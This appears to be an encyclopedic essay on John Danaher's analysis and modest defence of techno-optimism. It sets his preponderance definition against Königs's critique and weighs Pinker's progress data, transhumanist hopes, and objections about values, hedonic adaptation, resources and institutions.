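# John Danaher's "Techno-optimism: an Analysis, an Evaluation and a Modest Defence"

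## What Danaher means by techno-optimism

Techno-optimism is, loosely, confidence that technology will make the world go well. People who hold this view point to longer lives and falling poverty, and many expect new inventions to solve the remaining problems, including those caused by older inventions. The term covers anything from mild hope to complete certainty, and until recently few philosophers had tried to define it. In *Techno-Optimism*, a 2022 paper in *Philosophy and Technology*, the philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher tried to define the view and assess whether any version of it is defensible.

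Danaher works at the School of Law of the University of Galway in Ireland. He writes mostly about how robots, automation and artificial intelligence affect human life, and his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) asks how people might flourish without work. He wrote the 2022 paper because he saw that techno-optimism is common in industry and policy, while academics tend to distrust it and some call it superstition. He suspects that temperament has something to do with this. The philosopher Margaret Boden complained as early as 1966 that optimistic views were "not regarded as intellectually respectable". Danaher thinks a robust defence of techno-optimism is impossible because it would require knowledge of the future that nobody has, so he tries only to find out which forms of it are more respectable than others.

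### A definition built from pessimism

Danaher offers an ameliorative definition of techno-optimism. It proposes the concept people ought to use, given what they are trying to find out, whereas a descriptive definition reports how they already use the word. A critic therefore has to show that some other concept would serve the inquiry better, not just that ordinary speakers use "techno-optimist" differently.

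Danaher starts from pessimism because philosophers have analysed it more often than optimism. In a 2012 article, Paul Prescott treats pessimism as a stance, a set of attitudes and beliefs to which a person is committed over time. The pessimist is committed to the claim that the bad prevails over the good. Danaher reverses this and defines an optimist as someone committed to the claim that the good prevails over the bad, which is close to Boden's formula, a "preponderance of good over evil, happiness over misery". He calls this the preponderance view. It allows for degrees, since one optimist may think that the good prevails narrowly and another that it prevails by a wide margin.

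Danaher's definition of optimism leaves out several things that people confuse with it. Fatalism, the belief that the future is fixed, is compatible with optimism, since the fixed future might be good. Optimists can also have a low opinion of human beings. Danaher notes that some techno-optimists do, and that they expect machines to save us from ourselves. Optimists need not think that things are improving. A conservative optimist believes that good prevails now but fears that it may not last, and works to preserve it. Optimists can also believe that humans are powerless to bring about the good, as many religious optimists do, leaving the work to God. But they cannot believe that nothing has value, because then good could not outweigh bad.

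Danaher sets aside optimism about one's own life and deals with the impersonal kind, which concerns humanity as a whole and also its successors, since some techno-optimists expect us to turn into something else. He separates present optimism, the belief that good prevails now, from future optimism, the belief that it will. A person can hold either without the other. Optimism also varies in modal strength, since an optimist may say that good will certainly prevail, that it probably will, or only that it could. Danaher is a little uneasy about calling the last of these optimism, but he follows the philosopher Stewart Sutherland, who in 1981 accepted it as an "attenuated" but genuine form.

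Techno-optimism adds to optimism the claim that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Danaher deliberately leaves "key role" vague, so technology may be necessary for the good outcome, sufficient for it, or an important catalyst.

By "technology" Danaher mostly means material tools that people make to achieve their ends. He knows that tools also carry meanings (Bruce Springsteen's songs would make little sense to someone who thought of cars purely as transport), but he sides with the historian Jon Agar, who objects that a definition broad enough to include cultural meaning no longer separates technology from art. He leaves partly open whether laws, markets and ideas are also technologies. If they all are, then an anti-technology movement is itself a technology, which sounds absurd. Yet he thinks techno-optimism would be hard to defend if it ignored the institutions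 that select and test inventions. So he describes technology as "largely material" in the paper but "broadly defined" in the blog post that announced it, *Techno-Optimism* (2022).

Danaher's techno-optimist is also hopeful about technological production as a whole. Danaher finds this position more interesting to defend than hope about a single technology, such as penicillin or the chain saw. Technologies depend on one another. Artificial intelligence, for example, depends on digital electronics, which depend on electrical power.

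### Strong, moderate and weak forms

Danaher sorts the possible views along three dimensions in a table, which he offers as an illustration. A person can combine entries from different rows.

| Form | How far good prevails | Modal strength | Role of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | Important |
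| Weak | By a marginal distance | Possible | Important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

Real techno-optimists combine views from different rows. Danaher opens his paper with Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, answering a question about climate change in September 2019. According to BNN Bloomberg (2019), Bezos had begun that day's press conference by calling the state of the climate "dire". He went on to say that when people are determined and set themselves strong goals, "you can invent your way out of any box", and in the version Danaher quotes he added, "I'm sure we're going to do it."

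Bezos's remark is a strong form of optimism in its modal strength, because he was sure. It seems moderate on the role of technology, because invention solves the problem only when determined people take it up. It can't be classified on how far good prevails, because Bezos promised a way out of one particular problem without saying whether life afterwards would contain more good than bad. Read strictly, Danaher's definition therefore excludes the remark, although he calls it a classic example of techno-optimism. At that point in the paper, he describes the view as holding that technology, with human passion and ingenuity, is the key to "a better world". A few pages later, he argues that a comparative such as "better" is inadequate.

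*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen 2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, came out about a year and a half after Danaher's paper. It comes close to the strong row on how far good prevails. Andreessen expects material abundance for everyone, energy use a thousand times today's, and a population of 50 billion or more that spreads to other planets. He denies being a utopian, under the heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough".

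The role Andreessen gives technology is also close to the top of the table. He holds that everything good is "downstream of growth" and that technology is growth's only perpetual source, which makes technology necessary. He also writes that there is no material problem that more technology cannot solve, which suggests that it is sufficient, but he insists on free markets too and treats technology and markets together as the engine of progress. His view is very nearly the strong one if markets count as a technology, but falls short of it if only material tools do. Danaher leaves open whether institutions count as technology, so his analysis does not settle how to classify Andreessen's manifesto, the best-known techno-optimist text of recent years.

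Andreessen is least consistent about modal strength. In one passage he says the union of technology and markets "spirals continuously upward" and never ends. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that optimism is a duty because the future is open. Much of the manifesto attacks people and ideas that might stop the spiral, which Andreessen would hardly need to do if he thought success was certain. Most of the text fits the reading that he is certain what technology can do but much less certain that people will allow it.

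### Whether better is good enough

Danaher rejects the rival improvement view. On this view, an optimist need only think that things are getting better, or are better than they would otherwise have been, and a techno-optimist need only think that technology is the reason. This is probably what most people mean by "techno-optimism". The textbook chapter *A Critical Attitude to Technology* (Oxford University Press) describes technological optimists as people who stress that humans are much better off than ever before, largely thanks to innovation.

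Danaher first objects to defining optimism by comparing our world with other possible worlds. If our world is very good but could have been slightly better, anyone who compares it with that better world would have to call themselves a pessimist, which seems perverse. There are also endlessly many worlds to compare it with, some better and some worse, so whether a person is an optimist depends on which one they pick.

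In Danaher's best-known example, bad clearly outweighs good in the present, and the future is the same except that each of us gets one extra ice cream a week. That future is better, but nobody would call it grounds for optimism.

The obvious way to fix the improvement view is to require a substantial improvement. Danaher argues that any figure for "substantial", such as ten or a hundred times better, looks arbitrary. He says the least arbitrary meaning is an improvement large enough for good to outweigh bad, but that definition turns the improvement view into the preponderance view.

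This is less decisive than it looks, because words like "rich" and "tall" are useful even though they have no sharp boundary. The ice cream example also applies to Danaher's own threshold. If the world were just below the line, one extra ice cream a week could lift it just above, and a person who foresaw this would become an optimist, if a weak one. Danaher concedes that it is very hard to tell whether the world has crossed the line, but says that every account of optimism faces a similar difficulty. The difficulty is greater for his account. A person can say that one world is better than another just by ranking them, but to say that good outweighs bad in either, they need a zero point and some way of weighing every pleasure and freedom against every pain and loss.

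The philosopher Peter Königs defended the improvement view in a discussion note in the same journal, also in 2022. He first argues from ordinary usage that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world a much better place is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has never thought about the overall balance of good and evil. He finds the preponderance view even less plausible for single technologies, since a person can be optimistic about the gene-editing tool CRISPR without supposing that it will make good outweigh evil overall. Danaher could keep his definition for technology as a whole and use another for single inventions, but Königs thinks that would be ad hoc.

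Königs grants that an ameliorative definition can conflict with ordinary usage and still be acceptable. His more damaging objection is that Danaher's definition doesn't serve our purpose in asking whether to be optimistic about technology. We ask, he says, because we want to know whether to unleash it, regulate it, or stop it, and for that we need to know whether it will make things better or worse. Whether the good will outweigh the bad overall is a philosophical question with little bearing on that decision.

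Königs does not simply return to the improvement view, which he finds too crude because it has no room for risk. People seldom believe flatly that a technology will make things better. They think that several outcomes are possible, and they have rough ideas of how likely each one is and how good or bad it would be. Königs calls this an impact/probability distribution, and his techno-optimist is someone who believes that technology's distribution is favourable, meaning that we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. He tries the idea on three cases:

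- A technology is certain to do more good than harm. The distribution is favourable, and whoever believes in it is an optimist about that technology.
- A technology will very probably do a lot of good and has a small chance of doing negligible harm. This too is favourable.
- A technology has roughly an 80% chance of doing more good than harm and roughly a 20% chance of wiping out humankind. This is unfavourable, and the person who believes it is a pessimist, even though she thinks a good result much the likelier one.

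### Two test cases

Suppose technology is certain to raise the world's balance of good over bad from −50 to −10 on some scale. For Königs this is an easy case. The change is a gain of 40 with no risk, so we should welcome it, and anyone who expects it is a techno-optimist. For Danaher that person is not an optimist, because bad would still outweigh good. Someone who expects technology to move the world from −1 to +1 does count as one, even though the gain is one-twentieth the size.

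The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner holds something like the −50 to −10 view. He is a transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to overcome human limits) and calls himself a "positive pessimist". He thinks that life is mostly suffering and that technology makes it more bearable. In *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, Danaher (2023) replied that this made little sense as techno-optimism. He asked "relative to what?" life would be better if it remains endless suffering with a few more pleasant moments in it. Sorgner answered in *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture* that technology reduces the risk and intensity of suffering, which is reason enough to embrace it, and he strongly rejected Danaher's techno-optimism.

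Sorgner's odd label is helpful because it separates his pessimism about life from his positive view of technology. A techno-optimist, on Danaher's definition, must be positive about both. That definition suits someone who wants to know whether to face the future with hope, but it is awkward for someone deciding whether to fund a vaccine, who would want the forty points whatever the final balance. Königs's definition is better for his own purpose, and he does not say that it is the only legitimate one.

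Danaher does not seem to have replied to Königs. The 2023 essay restates the preponderance view a year after the discussion note, but the reference list in Danaher's reprint of the essay does not include Königs. Danaher's university publication list, which runs into 2025, does not include a reply either.

The 80/20 case causes Danaher more trouble. His moderate form of techno-optimism requires only that good be more likely than not to prevail, and the general argument he drafts for techno-optimists likewise requires only that it "probably" will. Suppose the world's balance of good over bad is now +10, and a new technology has an 80% chance of raising it to +30 and a 20% chance of ending the human race. Someone who believes this counts as a moderate techno-optimist, because they think good will probably prevail, despite the 20% chance of extinction. Danaher is concerned with technology as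 a whole, but the problem remains, because if one technology kills everyone, no other technology can make good prevail.

The problem arises because the table has a column for how far good prevails if it does prevail, but none for how bad things get if it does not. A 20% chance of mild disappointment therefore looks the same as a 20% chance of extinction.

Königs's verdict depends on an unstated premise. If we weigh each outcome by its probability, an 80% chance of a gain and a 20% chance of a loss are unfavourable together only if the loss is more than four times the gain. In the example the gain is 20 points, so the loss from extinction would have to be more than 80. If extinction only takes the balance from +10 to zero, the loss is 10 and the gamble looks attractive. To reach Königs's answer, one has to count the future generations who would never live, or give the worst outcome more weight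 than its probability alone would give it. Most people would probably do one or the other. But Königs gives no rule for deciding when a distribution is favourable, and he admits that many cases are harder than his three.

He is also a little too sure of how people talk. He thinks that someone who said we can be optimistic about AI because there is only a 20% chance of its destroying civilization would be making a cynical joke. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, reported Musk telling a summit in Riyadh something similar, apparently in earnest. Musk said AI was "most likely going to be great", with perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that it "goes bad", and called it a significant existential threat. His AI company was in talks to raise money at the time. He describes himself as "pathologically optimistic". He would count as an optimist by Danaher's probability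 test, provided that "great" means a world with more good in it than bad, but probably not by Königs's test if "goes bad" means extinction.

Danaher could fix his definition and keep the preponderance view by asking whether good outweighs bad when each outcome is weighted by both its likelihood and its size. The believer in the 80/20 gamble would then no longer count as an optimist if extinction were bad enough. If success is worth +30, extinction would have to rate below −120. The person who expects technology to lift the world from −50 to −10 would still not count as an optimist.

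## The case for strong techno-optimism and four objections to it

Danaher takes the skeleton of his argument from Margaret Boden, who held that a sensible optimist needs a statement of the facts, a list of values to judge them by, and a favourable verdict on the facts in light of those values. In *Techno-Optimism* he adds a claim about technology and turns the result into a template, which any argument for the view should fit:

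1. Techno-optimism is the right stance to take if good probably prevails over bad, now or later, and technology is probably a key reason why.
2. The facts premise lists the probable present or future facts.
3. The value premise lists the agreed criteria for deciding whether good prevails.
4. The evaluation premise holds that good probably prevails, given those facts and those criteria.
5. The technology premise holds that technology probably plays a key role in making premise 4 true.
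6. Therefore techno-optimism is the correct stance.

Premise 1 follows from Danaher's definition, so he expects critics to attack the other four. A pessimist can use the same template by swapping good and bad.

The repeated "probably" creates a small problem, because two claims can each be probable without being probable together. Suppose there is a 70% chance that good will prevail and, if it does, a 70% chance that technology will have played a key role. The chance that both are true is then only 49%. An optimist who wants the conclusion to be probable has to show that the two claims are probable together.

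### The present, according to Pinker

Danaher treats *The Future of Progress*, a chapter of the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), as the paradigm case for optimism about the present. World life expectancy has risen from 30 to 71 since the late eighteenth century. Back then, a third of children in the richest parts of the world died before they were five, and now 6% do in the poorest parts. Extreme poverty has fallen from almost 90% of humanity to less than 10%, and literacy has risen from 12% to 83%. Pinker has six dozen graphs of such trends, which also cover safety, democracy, equal rights and leisure.

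For the technology premise, Pinker (2018) traces each gain to its causes in his newspaper essay *The Enlightenment Is Working*. Vaccines, sanitation and antibiotics cut disease, while synthetic fertilizer, farm machinery and selective breeding held off famine. He attributes the fall in violent crime mainly to the rule of law and fairer courts, and the decline of war to democracy, trade and peacekeeping. The technology premise is therefore best supported for health and food, also the gains that critics find hardest to dismiss.

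Later figures support the long trend. According to Our World in Data's *Life Expectancy*, the global average rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, and people now live longer at all ages, so fewer infant deaths explain only part of the rise. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of people in extreme poverty at about 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026.

But these are comparisons with the past, and Danaher's evaluation premise requires good to outweigh bad. Someone could accept every one of Pinker's graphs and still think that the world is bad, though less bad than it was. After eight paragraphs of good news, Pinker himself goes through the same facts "from the bad rather than the good end": 700 million people in extreme poverty, almost a million children a year dead of pneumonia, more than two billion people under autocratic rule. He does so to show that progress is not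 utopia and ought to continue. Danaher takes the book to conclude, or to "seem" to conclude, that good now outweighs bad by a wide margin.

Pinker also argues that progress will probably continue, and his argument is better than simply extrapolating past trends. Gains support one another, since a richer country can pay for schools and clean air, and educated people tolerate fewer autocrats. None of his indicators follows a cycle in which losses regularly cancel the gains. Countries are unlikely to close their clinics just as they begin to benefit from them. He denies that progress is inevitable, but given the record so far, he thinks more of it is the best bet.

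The record since then is less encouraging. In *Global Progress*, a World Bank data story, Mahler and Wadhwa (2026) compared each country's progress with what countries at the same stage had typically managed over 75 years. If poverty usually takes ten years to fall from 20% to 15%, a country that does it in five has a speed of two. The average speed across all countries and six indicators is now the lowest in those 75 years. They estimate that 150 million fewer people would be extremely poor without the last decade's slowdown.

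Child mortality has followed a similar course. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) reports that deaths under five have more than halved since 2000, but that the pace of reduction has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. Pinker thought extreme poverty could approach zero within most of his readers' lifetimes. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, calculates that if countries stay on their current paths, the rate will instead rise from around 10% to around 15% by 2050, partly because populations are growing fastest in the poorest countries. Countries can change course, and the projection doesn't cast doubt on the gains already made, but it does weaken the argument from momentum.

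### The future, according to the transhumanists

Danaher observes that optimists about the present are often rather conservative about the future because they know that the gains are fragile. He turns to the transhumanists for bolder claims. The goods in their value premise include longevity, intelligence, happiness and material abundance. Their facts premise is the prediction that technologies now within reach will raise each of these far above anything humans have known.

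The transhumanists' best argument starts from the limits of Pinker's kind of progress. Medicine now lets most people reach old age, but they still decline and die. Transhumanists argue that if it was good to save children from smallpox, there is no obvious reason to stop at the diseases of eighty-year-olds, or to treat the present human lifespan as the right one. Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* that some posthuman ways of living would be very worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for human beings.

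Both are claims about value, so they support the value premise, and the facts premise has to be argued separately. A person can accept both claims and still doubt that anyone will build the technology or that it will work as hoped. The historical record gives the facts premise a little support by showing that average lifespan was never fixed, but helping more people reach 80 is a different task from helping anyone reach 150.

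Danaher suggests that Pinker's optimism about the present and the transhumanists' optimism about the future would together make a clear argument for techno-optimism. But the two views partly conflict. As Danaher notes, many transhumanists are deeply pessimistic about the present because people still age and die. Anyone who combines the two has to decide whether a world in which everybody dies by about 100 is already good, as the first half of the argument requires, or a calamity, which is what makes the second half urgent.

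### Disagreement about what is good

The first objection is to the value premise and, through it, to the evaluation premise. A critic may think a simple life is better than the higher incomes and wider choice of goods that an optimist may celebrate. Critics of transhumanism worry about trade-offs. Very long lives might become boring, and life extension might split society in two if only some people could afford it.

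Danaher's general reply is a strategy he calls "pluralistic overwhelm". The optimist, like Pinker with his long list, names many values and argues that things are good and improving on all of them. The critic must then either concede that good prevails on whichever value they care about, or deny that anything has value, in which case they can't be a pessimist either.

A third option for the critic is to accept every value on the list but argue that one of them, or one that the optimist left out, is getting worse and outweighs the rest. Suppose that good and bad start in balance, then nine values each rise by 10 points and one falls by 100. The total is −10, so the bad prevails. The 80/20 gamble that Königs (2022) put to Danaher in *What is Techno-Optimism?* has the same structure, with a risk of extinction in place of the falling value.

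Someone who gives full weight to animals may hold that the suffering in factory farms exceeds everything on Pinker's list, which is almost entirely about people. Someone else may argue that humanity has become less safe from itself. In 1800 nobody could have destroyed civilization, but now, as Pinker acknowledges, nine countries hold more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. He answers that stockpiles have shrunk by 85%, but they are still far above the 1800 level of zero. This example also weakens the technology premise, because technology created the danger.

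The length of the list is also weaker evidence than it seems. If gains support one another, as Pinker argues, then income, health and schooling tend to rise together, and an optimist who treats them as three independent gains may be counting one improvement several times.

So the reply fails as a dilemma. It still has some use, because the critic must say which value outweighs the others and why, and many would find that hard. A critic who prefers simple pleasures, for example, has to explain why they matter more than the lives of millions of children. The animal and extinction cases are much stronger, and more data on human welfare would not rebut them. The two sides would have to argue about how much each value matters, which makes sense only if there is a right answer. In his 2023 essay on Sorgner, Danaher argued that a compelling transhumanism must accept ethical objectivism, roughly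 the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, but he did not defend objectivism there.

### The treadmill

A subtler critic grants that things have improved but argues that people are no better off, because they get used to each gain and want more. Danaher traces this objection to Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century pessimist, who held that human desire is insatiable. The philosopher Nicholas Agar developed a modern version in *The Sceptical Optimist* (2015). Psychologists have long known that individuals adapt to good fortune and drift back towards their usual level of happiness. Agar argues that whole societies can do the same, so robots and new drugs will not make us radically happier.

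Pinker's evidence on adaptation is mixed. More than two-thirds of Americans say they are not very happy, about the same share as seventy years ago, although Americans have become far richer and safer. But he also reports that people in a majority of countries have become happier, which would not happen if people always adapted completely.

Danaher lists this objection as an attack on the value and evaluation premises, but it seems to do more harm to the technology premise. If people always return to the same level, whether good prevails depends on whether that level is good. If it is, good would have prevailed without the inventions too, so technology has no key role.

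His first reply is that the treadmill applies to few values. A person who lives to 150 is better off than one who dies at 70, even if each extra year adds less than the last. The same goes for escaping poverty or a fatal illness. Agar concedes that subjective well-being may be the only value that fades in this way. The reply is convincing for anyone who thinks that health and freedom matter in themselves, because getting used to them does not make them less valuable.

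Anyone who thinks that only happiness matters will want a further argument, and longer lives provide one if ordinary life is already worth living. Suppose that everyone adapts completely, and that an ordinary year is worth +1. Lengthening a life from 30 years to 71 then raises its total from 30 to 71. But Schopenhauer denied that ordinary life is worth living, and if an ordinary year is worth −1, the same increase in lifespan lowers the total from −30 to −71.

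Danaher's other reply to the hedonic treadmill objection is that technology could raise people's set point, the level of happiness they return to after good or bad events. The philosopher David Pearce wants to do this. The blogger reductholism explains in *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project* that Pearce would use genetic engineering and embryo screening to replace suffering with varying degrees of well-being. People would still adapt to a pay rise or a bereavement, but they would return to a happier normal state.

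In *The Other Side of Happiness*, the psychologist Brock Bastian (2018) complains that people who want to maximize pleasure rarely consider what success would mean. Pearce partly answers this, since his gradients would leave some experiences better than others and so preserve a reason to prefer one thing to another. The greater difficulty is that Pearce's remedy is still a proposal. It shows that the treadmill may not be permanent, which is enough for an optimist who claims only that good could prevail, but not for one who says it probably will. Agar has not become more hopeful. In *How to Think about Progress*, Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024) urge readers to lower their expectations of what breakthroughs will do for well-being, even when the breakthroughs come.

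### Finite resources and a dying universe

Environmental critics say that prosperity depends on using up finite resources, and that the gains will reverse when those resources run out or the damage from using them grows too great. These critics challenge the evaluation and technology premises and dispute some of the optimists' facts.

The optimists answer that as technology improves, an economy can produce more while taking less from nature, which is called decoupling. Danaher takes an example from the business scholar Andrew McAfee, who took it from the energy researcher Vaclav Smil. The first aluminium drinks cans, in the 1950s, weighed 85 grams. By 2011, after engineers had used computers to design thinner walls, a can weighed 12.75 grams, a reduction of 85%.

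Critics reply that the effect on nature depends on the total amount of aluminium used. The old cans took 85 grams each and the new ones take 12.75, so total use rises if the number of cans grows more than about 6.7 times. Over roughly 55 years, that is growth of only about 3.5% a year. Recycling can reduce the need for new metal, but thinning has a limit, because another 85% cut would leave a can of less than two grams.

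The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. Decoupling is relative when resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute when resource use falls while output grows. If output rises by 3% a year, emissions per unit of output must fall by more than 2.9% a year for total emissions to fall. Samuel Alexander and Jonathan Rutherford, whom Danaher cites for the critics' case, argued in 2019 that there was very little absolute decoupling and that carbon emissions were the most worrying case.

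Absolute decoupling has happened in some cases. By Pinker's figures, American sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 20 million tons a year to 4 million over the three decades to 2018, while Americans grew richer and drove further. But this example covers only one pollutant in one country. For carbon dioxide, Pinker gave a world figure of 38 billion tons a year and said only that consumption had "perhaps" peaked.

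The World Bank's 2026 data offer little support for optimism. Mahler and Wadhwa combine six indicators, including the carbon intensity of the economy (emissions per unit of output), and find that together they are improving at their slowest pace in 75 years. An average of six indicators can't show how carbon intensity is changing by itself, and even a rapid fall in it might be only relative decoupling. Their finding on cereal yield, the amount of grain produced per hectare, is more direct. Yield is about as plain a measure as there is of getting more from the same land, and it is improving at the slowest pace on record.

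Danaher does not rest his case on decoupling and offers three other replies. The best is that techno-optimism need not depend on economic growth, because technology might instead help people live well in a steady-state economy, one that stays about the same size. This fits his definition of techno-optimism, since good can outweigh bad in a world that has stopped getting richer. The reply doesn't help an optimist like Andreessen, who holds that everything good comes from growth and counts sustainability as an enemy idea. *To Race or to Rein*, a response to Andreessen from CASSE, a group that campaigns for a steady-state economy, defends limits to growth but also criticizes allies who idealize a pastoral life.

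Another reply, from the economist Julian Simon, is that growth depends on ideas, which are in principle infinite, so an economy can move to a new material when an old one runs short, as has often happened. But an infinite supply of possible ideas does not guarantee that someone will have the right one in time.

Danaher's last suggestion is to use the resources of other planets. If resource use grows by 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years, so once people use everything one Earth can supply, a second Earth would last them about 23 years. Space might support a prosperous civilization for a very long time, but not one whose material use keeps growing at that rate.

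A cosmic version of the objection is that the energy available for useful work is always decreasing, so the universe will eventually be cold and lifeless. The philosopher Dan Weijers replied in 2013 that physics is incomplete, and that if some multiverse theories are true, advanced technology might let life escape into new regions for ever. Danaher calls this "very speculative stuff" and thinks it supports only the possibility of lasting good.

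The eventual death of the universe refutes optimists who promise that good will prevail for ever, but it may not refute other optimists. A dead universe would contain no good, but no suffering either, so its arrival would not turn a positive total into a negative one. Danaher also argues, more practically, that if the end is coming anyway, people may as well enjoy the time before it.

### Tools and the institutions that choose them

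The insufficiency objection is aimed at the technology premise. People have to invent material technology, and they can use it for good or ill, as Danaher illustrates with the nuclear bomb. In *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress*, the philosopher Evan Arnet (2026) gives a more recent example, in which the technology was so harmful because it worked. Over 15 years Iran built a system of digital censorship and surveillance with help from Chinese companies, then used face recognition, internet blackouts and AI to crush protests in which at least 7,000 people died.

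The opposite view goes back to Alvin Weinberg, who popularized the "technological fix" in the 1960s. He thought it was easier to change people's tools than their minds. Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, define a techno-fix as a technological remedy for a social problem that needs little political power or economic incentive and no change in social norms. A standard example is the open streetcar, which passengers used to fall off. Fines and bans did little to help, so engineers designed closed cars, which worked without persuading passengers to be more careful.

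Some critics say that such fixes bring only temporary relief. Sætra and Selinger answer that past failures make future ones more likely but cannot prove that every fix must fail. They are right, and the streetcar fix did succeed. Closed cars removed the need to reform passengers, but an institution, whether a company or a city, still had to choose the better design and pay for it.

Danaher accepts most of the objection. He says a society that wants a good future needs three systems: one to generate and spread ideas, one to select those most likely to make good prevail, and one to turn the selected ideas into material things. He defends the third by arguing that Leonardo did not invent the helicopter by sketching it, since the sketch could not fly. He concludes that material technology is necessary but not sufficient, and that the same is true of ideas and institutions.

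This rules out the top row of Danaher's table, where technology is both necessary and sufficient, unless institutions themselves count as technology. It weakens the positions of Pinker and similar writers much less, because they already hold that markets, science or democracy determine which inventions spread.

Danaher admits that the selection system is the weak point. Markets select profitable ideas, democracies select what the majority prefers, scientific institutions select what researchers can replicate and their peers approve, and regulators select what complies with the official rules. None of them selects specifically for ideas that make good prevail over bad. Danaher thinks there is a rough correlation, so profitable and popular ideas are often beneficial, and he takes this to be in effect Pinker's argument.

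Child mortality shows how much can go wrong even after the selecting has gone well. Most of the 4.9 million deaths in 2024 were preventable with proven, low-cost treatments, according to the WHO release, but the treatments did not reach the children. Children in fragile and war-torn countries were nearly three times as likely to die as children elsewhere. Mahler finds a similar pattern in poverty. Of the 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050, 33 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. The overlap doesn't prove that these problems cause the poverty, since poverty can also cause conflict, but it suggests that a lack of inventions is not the main obstacle.

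A rough correlation may also become less reassuring as tools grow more powerful. The essay *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* grants that Andreessen's outlook was right for almost all of human history, but argues that the power of technology has since made it outdated. Occasional mistakes were tolerable when the worst product a market could select was a bad plough. A society that can build nuclear weapons needs a selection system that makes very few mistakes. Danaher asks for better incentives but does not describe such a system.

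## The modest version and whether belief can improve the future

Even a society with excellent institutions could not know what it will invent. Danaher calls the resulting objection the irrationality critique and considers it the most significant one he discusses. Critics use it against the facts premise and the technology premise of his template. It mostly doesn't apply to optimism about the present, because people who dispute Pinker's graphs can collect more data. But optimism about the future depends on technology that does not exist yet, so critics suspect that it reflects the optimist's character more than the likely state of the world.

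### Forecasts and faith

One version of the objection concerns climate policy. Predictions of carbon emissions depend on assumptions about how fast energy technology will improve. Keary (2016), in *The new prometheans*, argued that the models behind these predictions misunderstand how technology changes, and called climate policies that rely on them "a major gamble". As Danaher reports the argument, the modellers assume smooth, linear progress, whereas real progress has come in bursts of invention separated by long quiet periods, with a good deal of luck involved.

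Scientific American has carried a similar complaint, noting that leading climate models could not have accounted for the shale gas boom in the United States, which it says cut American emissions quickly and helped the economy. The models would also have missed how costly and difficult it was to fit wind and solar power into Germany's grid. If progress comes in bursts, forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Keary is still right about the gamble, because a government that relies on a smooth forecast is in trouble if the burst comes late. Agar and colleagues think people tend to be too hopeful. They describe a "horizon bias", the habit of believing that whatever we can imagine technology doing is nearly within reach.

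In 2017 the philosopher Alexander Wilson made a stronger charge against optimists who have no reliable probabilities but think that optimism will itself help to bring about a good future. He argues that deliberately overlooking the facts cannot change events unless later events can somehow affect earlier ones, so that people are rewarded for having had the right attitude. He concludes that techno-optimists are tacitly committed to retrocausation, in which an effect comes before its cause, and he regards this as superstition. Danaher adds that members of an online community of "rationalists" once worried that merely thinking about a hypothetical superpowerful AI might help to bring it into existence.

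Wilson overlooks a more ordinary explanation. Someone who believes she can learn to swim is more likely to get into the water and learn, so her belief comes before the result it helps bring about. It remains to be seen whether a whole society's belief in technology works like this, but the idea involves nothing magical. Aarhus University's notice of a talk by Wilson extends the charge to critics of technology such as the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who supposedly also appeal to retroactive causation. They can give the same answer, since a prophet of doom can change a town's future by frightening people into building flood defences.

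Danaher concedes a great deal to the objection, calling it "in a sense, unassailable", because we can plausibly predict only a few years ahead. One of his two replies that require no theory of belief is that if good already outweighs bad, optimists can aim to keep things roughly as they are, a practical task that needs no faith in future inventions. This reply depends on good outweighing bad now, which Pinker's graphs of improvement do not establish by themselves. Preserving the present also takes some foresight, since on Mahler's projection countries may have to change course just to stop extreme poverty from rising.

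Danaher also replies that pessimists lack reliable probabilities too. That is a fair answer to a confident pessimist, but a critic who makes no forecast can suspend judgement, and the weakness of the case for pessimism gives them no reason to become an optimist. Danaher doubts that anyone can stay perfectly neutral for long, since a slight change in perspective would tip them towards optimism or pessimism. Even if he is right, that isn't a reason to favour one over the other.

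### Optimism that depends on action

Danaher's main answer is to make optimism depend on what people do. He sets out his agency-based techno-optimism in four claims, adapting the wording from an anonymous reviewer:

1. It is rational to believe that it is at least possible, and perhaps probable, that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad.
2. Whether this possibility comes about depends to a meaningful extent on collective human agency. There is a chance of it if people select the right goals, make a concerted effort and build the necessary institutions.
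3. By believing that we can achieve this together, we make it more likely, because we become more likely to act in the ways required.
4. We should therefore cultivate the belief and act on it.

Few people would deny that a good future is possible or that human choices affect it. The claim that belief makes success more likely, which Danaher adapts from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, does need evidence.

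In *Optimism, Agency, and Success*, Bortolotti (2018) asks when optimistic beliefs help people reach their goals. She focuses mainly on what psychologists call positive illusions, which are people's tendencies to overrate their control over events, think themselves better than average, and expect their own futures to go well. Bortolotti points out that these beliefs need not be false, since some people who think they are above average are right. But the beliefs are formed in a flawed way, because people take in good news about themselves more readily than bad.

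Bortolotti thinks a belief leads to success when it supports agency, by giving people the sense that they are competent and that their goals are desirable and attainable. People who believe this keep going after a setback, whereas those who merely feel invulnerable may not prepare for one. She rejects the traditional view that true beliefs are good for mental health and false ones are bad for it. She also rejects the rival "trade-off" view that small distortions of reality help and large ones do harm, because some wildly inaccurate beliefs seem to help.

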